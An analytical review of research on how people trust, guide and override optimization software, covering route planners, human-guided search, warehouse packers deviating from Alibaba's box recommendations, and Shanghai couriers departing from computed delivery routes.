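A person deciding whether to let software plan a route has to judge both the software's ability and their own. *The effects of errors on system trust* (De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis, 2003) examined how errors in route planning affect trust in the system, self-confidence and the choice between automatic and manual planning.

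Separating trust from self-confidence matters because too much trust or too little self-confidence can lead someone to accept a poor suggestion. One driver takes a bad route because he overrates the planner. Another doubts the planner but has got lost so often that he trusts himself even less. Seeing the planner's mistakes might correct the first driver, but the second underrates himself and needs to find out how good his own routes are.

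Often neither driver gets this evidence, because nobody drives both routes under the same conditions. People may then rely on other people's opinions of the planner. *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation* (De Vries and Midden, 2008) studied such opinions as a basis for trust. Similarly, Layton and colleagues describe no feedback to the pilots in the flight experiment on how the storms developed, so a pilot who took the eastern route had no bad outcome to learn from.

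### Truck plans from four bots

*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, by Mary Frame, Jessica Armstrong and Bradley Schlessman, tested a larger and less expert group of 247 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to assign trucks to delivery regions to earn the most revenue. A long-haul truck could cover up to three adjoining regions and a short-haul truck up to two. Some deliveries needed refrigerated trucks or trucks for hazardous goods.

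Each participant first received a written explanation of the algorithm, a flowchart, example tables with notes, or no explanation. They then worked on four maps, and on each map a different simulated bot proposed a plan. The bots' plans were worth 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the best possible result. Participants could revise each plan before submitting it, and then rated their trust in the bot.

**Detailed explanations and trust.** Frame and colleagues predicted that people would trust the bots more after a detailed explanation than after a simple written one, but the paper reports no test of this. When participants ranked the explanations, 40% put the written one first, 32% the flowchart and 28% the tables, but in their comments about 40% preferred the tables. They rated the flowchart hardest to understand. These results don't show whether any explanation changed their trust, since a person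 can find an explanation clear and still doubt the bot.

**Accuracy and trust.** As the researchers also predicted, people trusted less accurate bots less, and trust was significantly higher for the perfect bot than for the 40% bot. But a bot's accuracy accounted for only 1.5% to 6.5% of the variation in trust, depending on the map. The paper's claim of successful calibration is generous, given that the best plan was worth two and a half times as much as the worst. Trust also fell as the session went on, regardless of the bot's accuracy.

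The remaining prediction was that people would perform worse with less accurate bots, and worse still if they trusted an unreliable one. The results supported the part about accuracy, as participants did significantly better with the perfect bot than with any of the other three. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the bots' mistakes.

A simpler explanation is that people with the perfect bot could get the best possible result by copying its plan, while people with any other bot had to find improvements. People would therefore do better with the perfect bot even if the faulty plans did not influence them. To show anchoring, the experiment would have needed a group that planned without a bot. If people revising the 40% plan did worse than that group, the bad plan would have harmed them.

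The other comparisons give little support to anchoring. Anchoring should have made the 40% bot more harmful than the 80% bot, but the paper reports significant differences only between the perfect bot and the rest. The bot's accuracy explained less than 4% of the variation in performance on the first two maps and no significant share on the last two. Large differences between the proposals led to only small differences in what people submitted, as in the knapsack experiment by Sühr and colleagues.

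People who said they knew more about algorithms tended to trust the bots more (a correlation of 0.25) and perform worse (−0.34). Self-reported experience with route planning showed the same pattern. Frame and colleagues suggest that these people may have relied too much on inaccurate bots, but the paper does not directly test whether trusting an inaccurate bot lowered performance.

That is possible, but these correlations cover all four bots. Trusting the perfect bot should have improved performance, so researchers would need to analyse the inaccurate bots separately to detect the harm from misplaced trust. Careless answers could also produce the pattern, because a participant who rates everything highly will report great expertise and trust, and will probably plan badly. The researchers screened participants for data quality, which reduces but does not eliminate this risk. Layton and colleagues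 found no apparent link between experience and performance among the pilots, whose experience was not measured on a rating scale.

It is also unclear whether the truck planners were complacent. The researchers designed the faulty plans to look plausible but contain errors that a novice could find by checking carefully. Participants had no time limit, so the only drawback of checking was the time it took. But the paper does not report how long they spent on each plan or whether they looked up the revenues.

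A participant might also notice that a truck was going to a poor region but fail to find a better set of regions for the whole fleet. They could then submit the same weak plan as someone who never checked, even though they had checked properly and would rightly report low trust in the bot.

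## Editing a solution and handing it back to the solver

A planner who notices one badly placed truck may not be able to rearrange the rest of the fleet around it, but a solver can. The planner can change part of the suggestion, lock the choices worth keeping, and have the solver complete the rest.

Around 2000, researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories built software that let people edit a solution and hand it back to the solver, a method they called human-guided search. *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) applies it to delivery routing, where trucks with limited capacity serve customers who accept deliveries only at certain times. The aim is to keep down the number of trucks and the distance they drive.

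### Marking what may change

Suppose the screen shows routes for four trucks with five customers each. A session might go like this:

1. The planner looks at the map. The routes of trucks C and D look tidy, but A and B criss-cross the same area.
2. She marks each customer's mobility as high, medium or low. The solver may move only high-mobility customers to another truck, and may not add anyone to a truck that has a low-mobility customer. She marks everyone on A and B high and everyone on C and D low.
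3. She starts the search. The solver tries moving one customer, then two at once, then three, and reports the best improvement so far.
4. She stops the search when further gains look unlikely, and the solver carries out the best change it has found.
5. She keeps the new routes or reverts to earlier ones. She can also move a customer by hand, after which the software reoptimizes the two routes affected.

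The marks let the solver evaluate more complicated changes sooner. Without them, there are 60 ways to move one customer to another truck and 30,780 ways to move three. With C and D frozen, there are only 10 ways to move one customer and 120 ways to move three.

Moving customers by hand can also help a solver escape a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. A solver that accepts only small improvements gets stuck at such a solution, like the knapsack holding only item A. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) describes people escaping local optima by removing a whole cluster of distant customers from a route. The solver would not readily have tried this, because removing one or two of them saved little distance. Most such attempts failed, but a series of them often led to a new best solution.

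A failed attempt costs only time, since the person can always go back to the best solution so far. Anyone who does so cannot end up with a shortfall against the suggestion they started from. But the solver could have used that time too, so the test of guidance is an equal-time comparison:

gain from guidance = cost of the unaided solution after T minutes − cost of the guided solution after T minutes.

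The T minutes should include the time the person spends looking and thinking.

### Ten guided minutes against the solver alone

Klau and colleagues made this comparison with a stronger solver based on tabu search. At each step, tabu search makes the best change available, even if that makes the solution worse, and temporarily forbids changes that would undo recent ones. This lets it escape some local optima without a person's help.

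Seven students took part, after two to four hours of training. In the Delivery problem, one truck with a limited driving distance had to deliver as many packages as possible to 300 customers. The Crossing problem was to rearrange the points of a network diagram so that as few lines as possible crossed. The students produced 20 results for each problem type, each from ten minutes of guided tabu search. The table compares these with the results of the same solver running alone for increasingly long times. The average lead combines the paper's wins and losses, and a negative lead means the solver alone did better.

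| Solver alone for | Delivery: guided won / lost | Average lead | Crossing: guided won / lost / tied | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 1.24 | 14 / 3 / 3 | 1.55 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 0.02 | 11 / 6 / 3 | −0.25 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | −0.48 | 10 / 8 / 2 | −1.15 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | −1.02 | 9 / 9 / 2 | −2.05 |

Guidance clearly helped at equal times, by roughly 2% of a typical Delivery score and 4% of a typical Crossing score. But another ten minutes of computing eliminated the average advantage on both problems.

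Klau and colleagues give a more favourable comparison, equating ten guided minutes with about 70 unguided ones. That figure comes from the average time the solver alone needed to catch up, which was 61 minutes on Delivery and 79 on Crossing. A minority of very slow cases pulls up the Delivery average, since the solver alone was ahead on half of those problems within 20 minutes. On Crossing, it had still not caught up on nine of the 20 problems after 150 minutes, though its wins there were by a wider margin than those of the guided search.

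The students came from selective universities, and the stated goal was to show that some people can guide a search, not that most can.

In the same experiment, the apparent value of guidance depended heavily on the solver. Students also guided a simpler, greedy search, which takes any improvement as soon as it finds one. On Delivery, the greedy solver alone needed more than 150 minutes on average to match ten minutes of their guidance, while tabu search alone needed 29. On Crossing, the times were 135 and 25 minutes. A better algorithm could therefore replace much of what people had added to the weaker one.

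A set of standard graph-drawing methods did better on Crossing than even the tabu solver. They averaged 36.63 crossings, while the tabu solver with its best setting averaged 37.9 after five minutes without guidance. The optimum averaged 33.13.

### Improving solutions after hours of computing

People could still help after the solver had run for a long time. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009), a survey of the project, reports results on standard delivery-routing problems. After 90 minutes of computing and 90 minutes of guidance, the solutions needed 11.88 trucks on average, compared with 12.06 after the solver ran alone for 20 hours. The best known solutions needed 11.5. Guidance evidently helped, since the solver alone had nearly seven times as long, although the solver was a simple one.

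In another experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, spent half an hour improving solutions that tabu search had produced in five hours. Unguided runs continued from the same solutions for up to ten more hours. Lower scores are better:

| Problem | Trials | Start | Half an hour guided | Ten more hours unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4 | 61.46 | 60.86 | 60.94 |
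| Crossing | 8 | 253.13 | 251.13 | 250.75 |
| Job scheduling | 6 | 958 | 952.33 | 954 |

The 2002 paper claims that users improved the solutions more than another ten hours of computing did. This was true on average for Delivery and job scheduling but not for Crossing. The differences are all small, and 18 trials by experts cannot show what ordinary users would achieve.

The packing results look stronger. The task was to fit rectangles into a strip of fixed width, using as little of its length as possible. The solver first ran for two hours on each of 15 problems with 49 to 97 rectangles, and its packings came within 3.3–4.3% of the optimum on average. Users then froze the well-packed areas, reran the solver on the rest and made repairs by hand. They got one percentage point closer to the optimum in about 15 minutes on average, and never took more than half an hour.

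Klau and colleagues acknowledge that this was not quite a direct comparison, because users had a target score to reach. They do not report how much the solver would have gained from another 15 minutes, but after two hours the gain would probably have been less than a point.

### Which parts of the search people do well

Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, tested the separate skills people need to guide a solver. Three experienced users worked on delivery problems with 100 customers.

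Users focused the search by marking the customers on ten sets of routes, and the solver searched within those limits for two minutes. The researchers compared this with two minutes of search without marks. All three users' searches were well ahead for the first 30–40 seconds, but only one was still ahead after two minutes. The timing excluded the minutes users spent marking customers, which an unmarked search could have used, so the early lead is less impressive.

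Two novices later tried about 40 sets of routes each. After two minutes, their marked searches achieved 52% of the best improvement found by any search, compared with 40% for the unmarked ones. The two often did well on different routes, so having several people mark the same problem might help.

**Choosing individual customers.** Three users tried to pick customers whose reassignment could form part of an improvement. About 11% of customers qualified, and between 9% and 19% of the users' choices were right. One user did no better than chance. Another participant commented that choosing the best customer to move is "what the computer is good at".

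Users stopped the search after 57 to 59 seconds on average and achieved 74–81% of the improvement available in two minutes, compared with the 68% they would have achieved by always stopping at 60 seconds. They used the progress reports to judge when to stop, although in the electrician experiment such reports also raised trust in a poor solver.

### Starting the solver from a person's plan

A person can also draw up a whole plan and let the solver improve it. In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri E., Miloradović and colleagues tested this at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Their 16 participants planned missions for underwater robots. Each task needed a robot with the right sensor, and the aim was to finish the whole mission as early as possible.

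In three of the six missions, participants planned from scratch, and in the other three they tried to improve an existing plan. The smallest mission had 10 tasks, 2 robots and a 4-minute limit, and the largest had 32 tasks, 4 robots and a 10-minute limit. Participants could check at any time how far their plan was from the best one the solver had found in two hours, which a real planner would not be able to do.

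The solver was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of plans and repeatedly makes random changes to some of them in search of better ones. It is a metaheuristic, meaning that it searches by general rules and does not guarantee an optimum. The researchers ran it once from each plan a participant had submitted and the same number of times without those plans.

The solver alone beat people alone on five of the six missions. On the sixth, the medium-sized replanning mission, the difference was not significant. Giving the solver people's plans made no difference on the two small missions and no significant difference on the medium-sized mission planned from scratch (p = 0.18). On the other three missions, the solver did significantly better with people's plans than alone. The largest reported gain was on the medium-sized replanning mission, where the median cost fell from 54,000 to 49,000,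 about 9%.

Part of that gain may have come from the variety of participants' edits rather than their skill. When replanning alone, the solver always started from the same existing plan and reached much the same result each time. Participants' edits gave it many different starting points. Random edits would have done so too, but the experiment didn't test them. The large mission planned from scratch is better evidence for human skill, because there the unaided solver started from random plans and people's plans still led to better results (p = 0.00013).

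Ameri E. and colleagues also measured how much the solver changed its starting plans. They wrote each plan as a list and counted the positions at which the first and last versions differed (the Hamming distance). On all three missions planned from scratch, the median distance was smaller when the solver started from a person's plan than from a random one, apparently because people's plans were closer to good solutions.

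The measure is crude because moving the first of five tasks to the end changes all five positions, although the other four tasks remain in the same order. A person's plan could help the solver even when it was invalid, for example because it left out a task. On the medium-sized mission planned from scratch, a good proportion of the invalid plans led the solver to the best solutions found.

The two methods used the same number of solver runs but different amounts of total time. Each run took less time than participants had for planning, so the solver alone could have run longer while they worked. Ameri E. and colleagues think more computation would probably remove most of the difference. They already had plans from the two-hour runs but used them only to give participants feedback.

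### Guiding artificial ants

Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2017) wrote in *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach* that there was still little quantitative evidence for involving people in algorithms. They studied the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, using ant colony optimization. In this method, simulated ants build many routes and leave a marker called pheromone on the links they use. Later ants are more likely to choose links that are short or carry a lot of pheromone.

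In a later experiment by the group, 26 students played 95 games in which they steered a snake between apples that represented places on the route. Whenever a player reached an apple, the program quintupled the pheromone on the link just travelled and ran five more rounds of the algorithm. The players only wanted to collect the apples quickly and did not know that they were guiding a solver.

With players' help, the program found routes that were 2.5%, 1.2% and 2.3% shorter on the three maps than those from separate runs without a player. These routes were also shorter than the players' own, so the program was not just copying the players' routes.

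This does not show that the aided algorithm does better than the unaided one in the same amount of time. The researchers do not report how many rounds the unaided runs had, and the aided algorithm did not run while the snake was moving. They chose the factor of five after trying others, including a factor of two that had no significant effect. A simple rule for choosing which links to strengthen might have done as well as the players, but the researchers did not test one.

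### How much a stronger solver leaves to improve

In some cases, better algorithms removed the need for guidance. While watching their packing software run, Klau and colleagues noticed that it could rule out bad packings earlier. They added checks to do this, and the program then solved 25-rectangle problems to optimality in 96 seconds on average, leaving users nothing to improve. People found the solver for a simplified protein-folding problem hard to guide. But a tool built to help them move several parts at once gave the solver a new kind of move, and the solver then found the best solutions known at the time for three test problems.

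The 2009 survey left open whether guidance matters more or less as algorithms get faster. The electrician experiment by Liu and colleagues (2022) offers a more recent indication, although it did not compare equal times. People with the re-solve button improved half of the medium solver's plans but only one of the good solver's. They had more limited tools than people using human-guided search, where the solver could also move customers between routes.

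## Warehouse packers who change the recommended box

People who guide a solver change its solution because they hope to improve it, but a warehouse packer may also change one simply because it is awkward to carry out. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of change in the warehouses of the Alibaba Group, a Chinese online retailer, and then tested an algorithm that allows for them in advance.

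For each order, Alibaba's original algorithm prescribed a box, the items to put in it and the sequence for packing them. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. They typically took a larger box than recommended, which also used more material, according to an earlier abstract of the paper, which Northwestern University lists under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

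### A box that is big enough but slow to pack

The algorithm solves a bin-packing problem with three-dimensional items and boxes of several sizes. Other warehouses divide the work in the same way. Warehouse Science's *The company and its DC operations* describes an office products wholesaler whose software assigns items to boxes, which a packer then fills.

According to Sun and colleagues, conventional packing algorithms concentrate on using as much of the box as possible:

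volume utilization = total volume of the items ÷ volume of the box.

A box with high utilization saves cardboard and shipping space, but it can be hard to pack. For example, an order of six flat cartons, each 20 × 20 × 10 cm, and three 10 cm cubes has a total volume of 27,000 cm³, exactly the volume of a box that measures 30 cm each way. The items fill this box completely, but they fit only if two of the cubes go in opposite corners and the third goes in the centre.

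The box has eight corners, and no carton is long enough to reach two of them, so the six cartons fill at most six corners and cubes must fill the rest. If the box is divided into three 10 cm layers, in any direction, each layer has room for nine 10 cm cubes. A carton always takes up none, two or four of those places, so each layer must contain an odd number of cubes. Since there are only three cubes, each layer contains exactly one. Two cubes in corners avoid sharing a layer only if they are in opposite corners of the box, so the third must go in the centre.

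A packer is unlikely to work this out at a packing station. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Teams* (2019), a study of packing in two dimensions, people tended to place larger objects first and put them in the corners. Someone who puts all six cartons in first can't finish this order, because the central cube has to go in before the last cartons block its place.

Suppose the next size up is 40 × 30 × 30 cm. The cartons go in as two stacks of three, and the cubes go in the gap beside them. This arrangement is easy to see, but it fills only 75% of the box, so an algorithm that maximizes volume utilization will never choose that box if everything fits in the smaller one.

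### Smaller boxes and larger boxes

Sun and colleagues propose two reasons for the overrides. *Information deviations* happen because workers have information that the algorithm lacks, which gives them a better solution. *Complexity deviations* happen because workers dislike the prescribed packing, cannot carry it out exactly, or choose not to.

Whether packers switch to a smaller or larger box helps to tell the two apart. According to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), the algorithm in the study did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. Suppose the database lists a coat as 40 × 30 × 20 cm. The algorithm would rule out a box 30 cm long, but a packer can fold the coat once more to make it fit. The packer's knowledge that the coat folds is private information, like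 a driver's knowledge of local streets.

Sun and colleagues hypothesize that workers who took a larger box than recommended wanted to save themselves packing effort. Workers may also depart from the instructions when an order has many items or unusually shaped items, according to Miller (2020), *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an account from the business school where Sun's co-author Dennis Zhang works.

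The direction of a switch is better evidence for the first mechanism than for the second. If a worker closes the lid on a smaller box than the one recommended, the algorithm's box was unnecessarily large. But a switch to a larger box doesn't show whether the items would have fit in the recommended one, because they would fit in the larger box either way.

Packers may also switch to a larger box in some cases because they have information the algorithm lacks. A vase may need padding that the algorithm left no room for, or the database may list a carton as 9 cm thick when it is 10. The link between switching and the number of items does not rule this out, because an order with more items has more measurements that could be wrong. A researcher could separate bad measurements from difficult packing by measuring the items again and checking whether a skilled packer can fit them in the recommended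 box.

The algorithm may also have made mistakes on packages that workers packed as instructed. If it prescribed a large box for a coat that could be folded to fit a smaller one, and the packer used the large box, the record shows no deviation. Folding takes effort, and a packer with many orders waiting has little reason to look for a smaller box when the prescribed one works. The 5.8% therefore measures only how often workers overrode the algorithm, which may differ from how often they had reason to.

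### Predicting the switch

Sun and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to deal with switches to larger boxes. It works in four steps:

1. For each new order, a machine-learning program estimates the chance that a worker will switch to a larger box than the original algorithm would prescribe.
2. If the estimate is above 50%, the order becomes a "targeted package". (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report this threshold.)
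3. The algorithm prescribes a larger box for the targeted packages and leaves the other prescriptions as they were.
4. The worker packs the order and can still choose a different box.

The redesigned algorithm would ideally predict that a packer will probably give up on the 30 cm box for the order of cartons and cubes, and prescribe the 40 cm box from the start.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the switch is and what it costs. Let p be the chance that the worker will switch, t the cost of the time lost in switching and m the extra cost of the larger box. If the algorithm prescribes the small box, the expected extra cost is p × (t + m), because a worker who switches loses time and uses the larger box anyway. If it prescribes the larger box, the extra cost is m for certain. The larger box is therefore the better prescription when

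p > m ÷ (t + m).

If the larger box's extra cost equals the cost of the time lost to a switch, the algorithm should prescribe the larger box whenever the chance of a switch is above 50%. If the extra cost is a quarter of the cost of the lost time, the threshold should be 20%.

### The field experiment

The researchers tested the redesigned algorithm in working warehouses from 27 August to 9 September 2018. They randomly assigned each order to the redesigned or the original algorithm. Van Mieghem and colleagues report that the experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

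The experiment randomized orders rather than workers, so the same packer could handle orders from both algorithms, and differences in skill between packers should not bias the comparison. But what packers learned from one algorithm may have affected how they treated the other. If sensible boxes from the new algorithm made packers more willing to follow instructions in general, they would also have changed the original algorithm's boxes less often, and the experiment would understate the new algorithm's benefit.

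Workers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted packages (those the program expected workers to repack) under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the redesigned one. These rates come from the published version of the paper. The earlier abstract, which gives the size of the experiment, has slightly different rates. The average packing time of the targeted packages fell by 4.5%.

The fall in switching is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each group had only 2,000 targeted packages, a gap of 5.7 percentage points would be about four times its standard error, and those 4,000 packages would be only 0.5% of the packages in the experiment.

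However, the targeted packages can't have been a large part of the total. If workers still departed from the original algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of all packages during the experiment, and switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the targeted ones, at most about one package in five was targeted. The time saved across the whole warehouse would then be at most about 1%, or somewhat more if targeted packages take longer to pack than others.

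The program was good at finding orders that workers were likely to repack, but it overestimated the risk. Workers switched boxes on 29.5% of the orders it selected, about five times the overall rate of deviations, but the program had estimated a chance above 50% for each one. About seven in ten of the targeted packages therefore did not need a larger box to prevent a switch. The estimates may have been too high because switches are rare. When researchers train a program to predict rare events, they often include extra examples of them in the sample, which raises all its estimates.

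The redesigned algorithm reduced the rate of switching by only a fifth. If everyone who switched had wanted the next size up, prescribing that size should have eliminated nearly all the switches. Some of the new boxes may still have been too small to pack quickly. Or some packers may habitually take a box one size larger than whatever is recommended. Packers who do this because they dislike the algorithm would do the same with the redesigned one.

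### What the time saving is worth

The two results give a rough estimate of how much time a switch wastes. For every 100 targeted packages, the redesigned algorithm prevented 5.7 switches and saved the time it takes to pack 4.5 packages. If all the saved time came from preventing those switches, each switch had added about 79% of the normal packing time for one package. That is plausible if a worker nearly fills one box, then empties it and starts again in another.

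But the larger box probably also saved time for workers who would have persisted with the smaller one, because they didn't have to hunt for the right arrangement. If it made packing 3% faster for the roughly 70% of packages that would have stayed in the smaller box, that would account for nearly half of the total saving. Each switch would then have added about 42% to the normal packing time.

Saving packing time this way uses more cardboard. If the algorithm moved every targeted package up one size, most went into a larger box than workers would otherwise have used. If a package takes two minutes to pack, a 4.5% saving is about five seconds. The change saves money only if the extra cardboard and shipping space cost less than those five seconds of a packer's time.

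Reports differ on the savings and on material costs. Miller writes that box material may cost more but that fewer delays would save more than that, and puts the potential saving at over $2.6 million a year. Washington University in St. Louis' *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020) puts it at over $3 million and says that the algorithm also reduces material costs. Miller's account of material costs fits the switching rates better. Moving targeted packages up one size could reduce total box sizes only if the 29.5% of workers who switched under the original algorithm had gone up more than three sizes on average. Both savings figures are projections for the company, not measurements from the two weeks.

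### Building mistakes into the algorithm

An algorithm that adapts to packers' overrides also adapts to the mistaken ones. A packer may take a larger box than the one recommended because the smaller one is impractical, because he has misjudged it, or because he can't be bothered to try it. The algorithm predicts only whether he will switch, so all three reasons raise the predicted chance of a switch equally.

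The lower switching rate is a weak answer to this objection, because part of the fall may come from how switches are counted. If a packer puts the cartons and cubes in the 40 cm box under both algorithms, this counts as a switch under the original algorithm but as following the instructions under the redesigned one. The rate also leaves out switches to smaller boxes, so it would not rise if a packer received an unnecessarily large box and went back to the smaller one.

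The fall in packing time is a better answer because it measures the work itself. The researchers assigned orders to the two algorithms at random, and the average includes every kind of switch, so the result shows that larger boxes for these packages saved time even though some of the predicted switches were mistakes. Why workers switch may not matter much to a company that has cheap cardboard and must choose between the two algorithms soon.

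The experiment shows that the larger box was better than the small box with the existing instructions, but not that it was the best remedy. This limitation matters more if a company could help its packers use the small box instead. A diagram showing one cube in the centre of the box might have let them pack it quickly, saving both time and cardboard. Testing this would have required a third group of orders with the original box and better instructions.

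A company could also compare packers with one another. If one worker packs nearly all such orders quickly in the prescribed box and another switches boxes on half of them, the second worker's switches probably reflect skill or habit more than the boxes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made a similar comparison in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's help. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. Training the algorithm to imitate the average judge's overrides would therefore make it worse.

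Bail is a prediction problem, and judges' private information differs from packers', so the 90% figure doesn't show how many packers are mistaken. Overrides in business also shouldn't all be treated alike. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode the software's recommendations 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides increased profitability for products in a growth stage and reduced it for products in decline. The merchants' advantage was apparently greatest where the software had little sales history to learn from. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction by redesigning the algorithm around switches to larger boxes, but not around switches that rely on a packer's knowledge of which items fold.

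Repeated retraining could make the recommended boxes larger each time, which could be a bigger problem than any single mistake. Suppose the company trains the next version of the program on what packers did with the redesigned algorithm. Packers who always go one size up will now be taking boxes two sizes above the original. Trained on those choices, the new program will recommend even larger boxes, and this will continue until packers stop switching or the program reaches the largest size. Sühr and colleagues described a similar loop, in which each model is trained on people's responses to the previous one. The field experiment lasted two weeks and tested one redesign, so it can't show whether boxes would keep growing. A company could guard against this by still recommending the original box for a small random share of the targeted orders and checking whether the larger box still saves time.

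### Other ways to respond to overrides

When workers override an algorithm because it lacks information, the obvious remedy is to add that information. *Multibox Three-Dimensional Packing Problems for Heterogeneous Extrudable Items* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents a packing method for online retail that allows for items that can be squeezed. The method sorts items from largest to smallest and packs them in layers, to use few packages and leave little empty space. A method like this could remove some of the reasons workers switch to a smaller box, but its tighter packings might give them more reasons to switch to a larger one.

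A company can also try to stop people from overriding. *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (Shopifreaks, 2026) summarises a Business Insider report about software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move to busier parts of the warehouse. Managers were overriding, disabling or dodging it, and Amazon was planning stricter enforcement. Enforcement blocks useful overrides along with harmful ones. If a warehouse forbade packers to change boxes, they would have to struggle with the 30 cm box and put the folded coat in a box it did not need.

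Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call the Alibaba adjustment ad hoc and offer a more general method, which they call adherence-aware optimization. It includes the chance that people will not follow the advice in the calculation that produces the advice. If π_alg is the recommended way of acting, π_base is what the person would do without it and θ is the chance that the person follows the recommendation at each step, then the person's actual behaviour is

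π_eff = θ × π_alg + (1 − θ) × π_base.

The method looks for the recommendation that makes π_eff, the policy workers actually carry out, perform best. When one step depends on another, this can differ from the recommendation that would be best if everyone followed it. Suppose a tight packing is worth 10 if the worker completes it and nothing if he abandons it halfway, while a loose packing is worth 7 whatever he does next. If θ is the probability that he completes a tight packing he has begun, that packing is worth 10θ on average, so the algorithm should recommend the loose one when θ is below 0.7. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from a plan can make it perform arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm alone and the person's existing habits.

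For a single choice of box, a constant θ doesn't affect which box the algorithm should recommend. The recommendation matters only when the worker follows it, so the best box is the right one to recommend however often workers comply. Alibaba had a reason to change its algorithm's recommendations because workers were more likely to switch from some recommended boxes than from others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cover such cases in an extension of their model. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, likewise argue that designers should model how a recommendation affects people's decisions, as well as how well it predicts outcomes.

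*Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (2021) applies the idea to errors, using a warehouse packer as its example. The packer mistakes an order that needs a medium box for one that fits a small box, and tries to pack it in the small one. This unintentional override causes the same kind of delay as a deliberate one, and a plan that would be optimal without such mistakes can perform badly if people make them often. Planning for these errors means preferring instructions that still work tolerably well when the packer misjudges an order.

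None of these methods necessarily reduces the number of overrides. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet aim for better results rather than greater adherence, and the two goals can conflict. If cardboard became expensive enough, the best algorithm would keep recommending the small box for orders where three in ten packers switch boxes, because the other seven would save more than the switches cost.

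## Delivery drivers who depart from the planned route

Sun and colleagues could compare packing times for similar orders under two algorithms, but researchers who study delivery routes usually know only how long the driver's own route took, because nobody drove the planned one that day. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, a working paper from IESE Business School (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025), estimates the difference in time between the two routes for 54,390 routes in Shanghai. It concludes that couriers lose a lot of time by going to nearby stops first. The evidence that couriers prefer nearby stops is good, but the estimate of the lost time is much less reliable.

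### What a route planner minimizes

Route planners usually start from the travelling salesman problem. For a courier who does not have to return to the start, the task is to put n stops in the order s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that minimizes

c(start, s₁) + c(s₁, s₂) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, sₙ),

where c(i, j) is the cost of going from i to j, in kilometres or minutes. A round of 14 stops allows about 87 billion orders.

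A solver can find the best order of stops only for the factors included in its objective. *ParkSense*, a 2026 paper on where delivery drivers should park, cites a median of 8–10 minutes spent looking for a space in dense city centres and describes couriers studying satellite pictures to find out whether a building's entrance is at the front, side or rear. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) lists traffic congestion among the factors that drivers consider but the solver's objective omits. Arikan and Witt, in *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, add the best time to visit a business and which neighbours will take a parcel for someone who is out. They think a company could hardly collect all this knowledge and keep it up to date.

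Suppose stops A, B, C and D lie in that order along a straight road, 1 km apart, and the depot is 1 km before A. Driving takes 3 minutes per kilometre and each delivery takes 3 minutes. The courier leaves at 9:00. B is a shop that opens at 9:30, but the solver's data doesn't include its opening time.

| | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 km | 6 km |
| Time according to the solver | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
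| Actual time | 45 minutes | 33 minutes |

The solver proposes visiting the stops in the order A, B, C, D. A courier who follows this route reaches the shop at 9:09 and waits 21 minutes. A courier who leaves the shop until last drives 2 km more but finishes 12 minutes earlier, even though the solver calculates that this route takes 6 minutes longer.

### The Shanghai routes

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul used a public dataset from Cainiao, a large Chinese delivery company. It covers all the routes of 1,733 couriers in Shanghai over six months, about 1.4 million deliveries. They split each courier's day wherever consecutive deliveries were at least two hours apart, and kept the stretches with 3 to 19 stops. They left out stretches with more stops, which were the hardest to plan, because finding the exact optimum took too long.

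The dataset doesn't record what navigation tools the couriers had. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated the fastest route afterwards from predicted travel times, and recalculated it from the courier's new position after every delivery. They count a deviation whenever the courier's next stop differs from the next stop on that route. Some couriers may never have seen a suggested order, and others may have followed a different one, so it is unclear whether they overrode any suggestions.

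Couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time on average. The rate was about 65% with two packages left and below 30% with 14 or more. A courier choosing at random would pick the computed stop 50% of the time with two stops left and 7% with 14. When many stops remained, couriers therefore matched the computed choice much more often than chance would predict, even though they departed from it more often than they did near the end of the route.

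### The pull of the nearest stop

To find out what drew couriers to a stop, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul fitted a standard choice model to 354,190 decisions. It gives every remaining stop a score V, a weighted sum of its features, and the chance that the courier goes to stop j next is

exp(Vⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(V) over all the remaining stops.

When distance, time and position were equal, the odds of a courier choosing a stop were 1.65 times as high if it was next on the computed route. But if the computed next stop was more than 37% further away than another stop, in both distance and time, the model predicts that couriers would be more likely to choose the nearer one. They also favoured stops on the outer edge of the remaining area, whose odds of being chosen were 1.48 times those of stops inside it.

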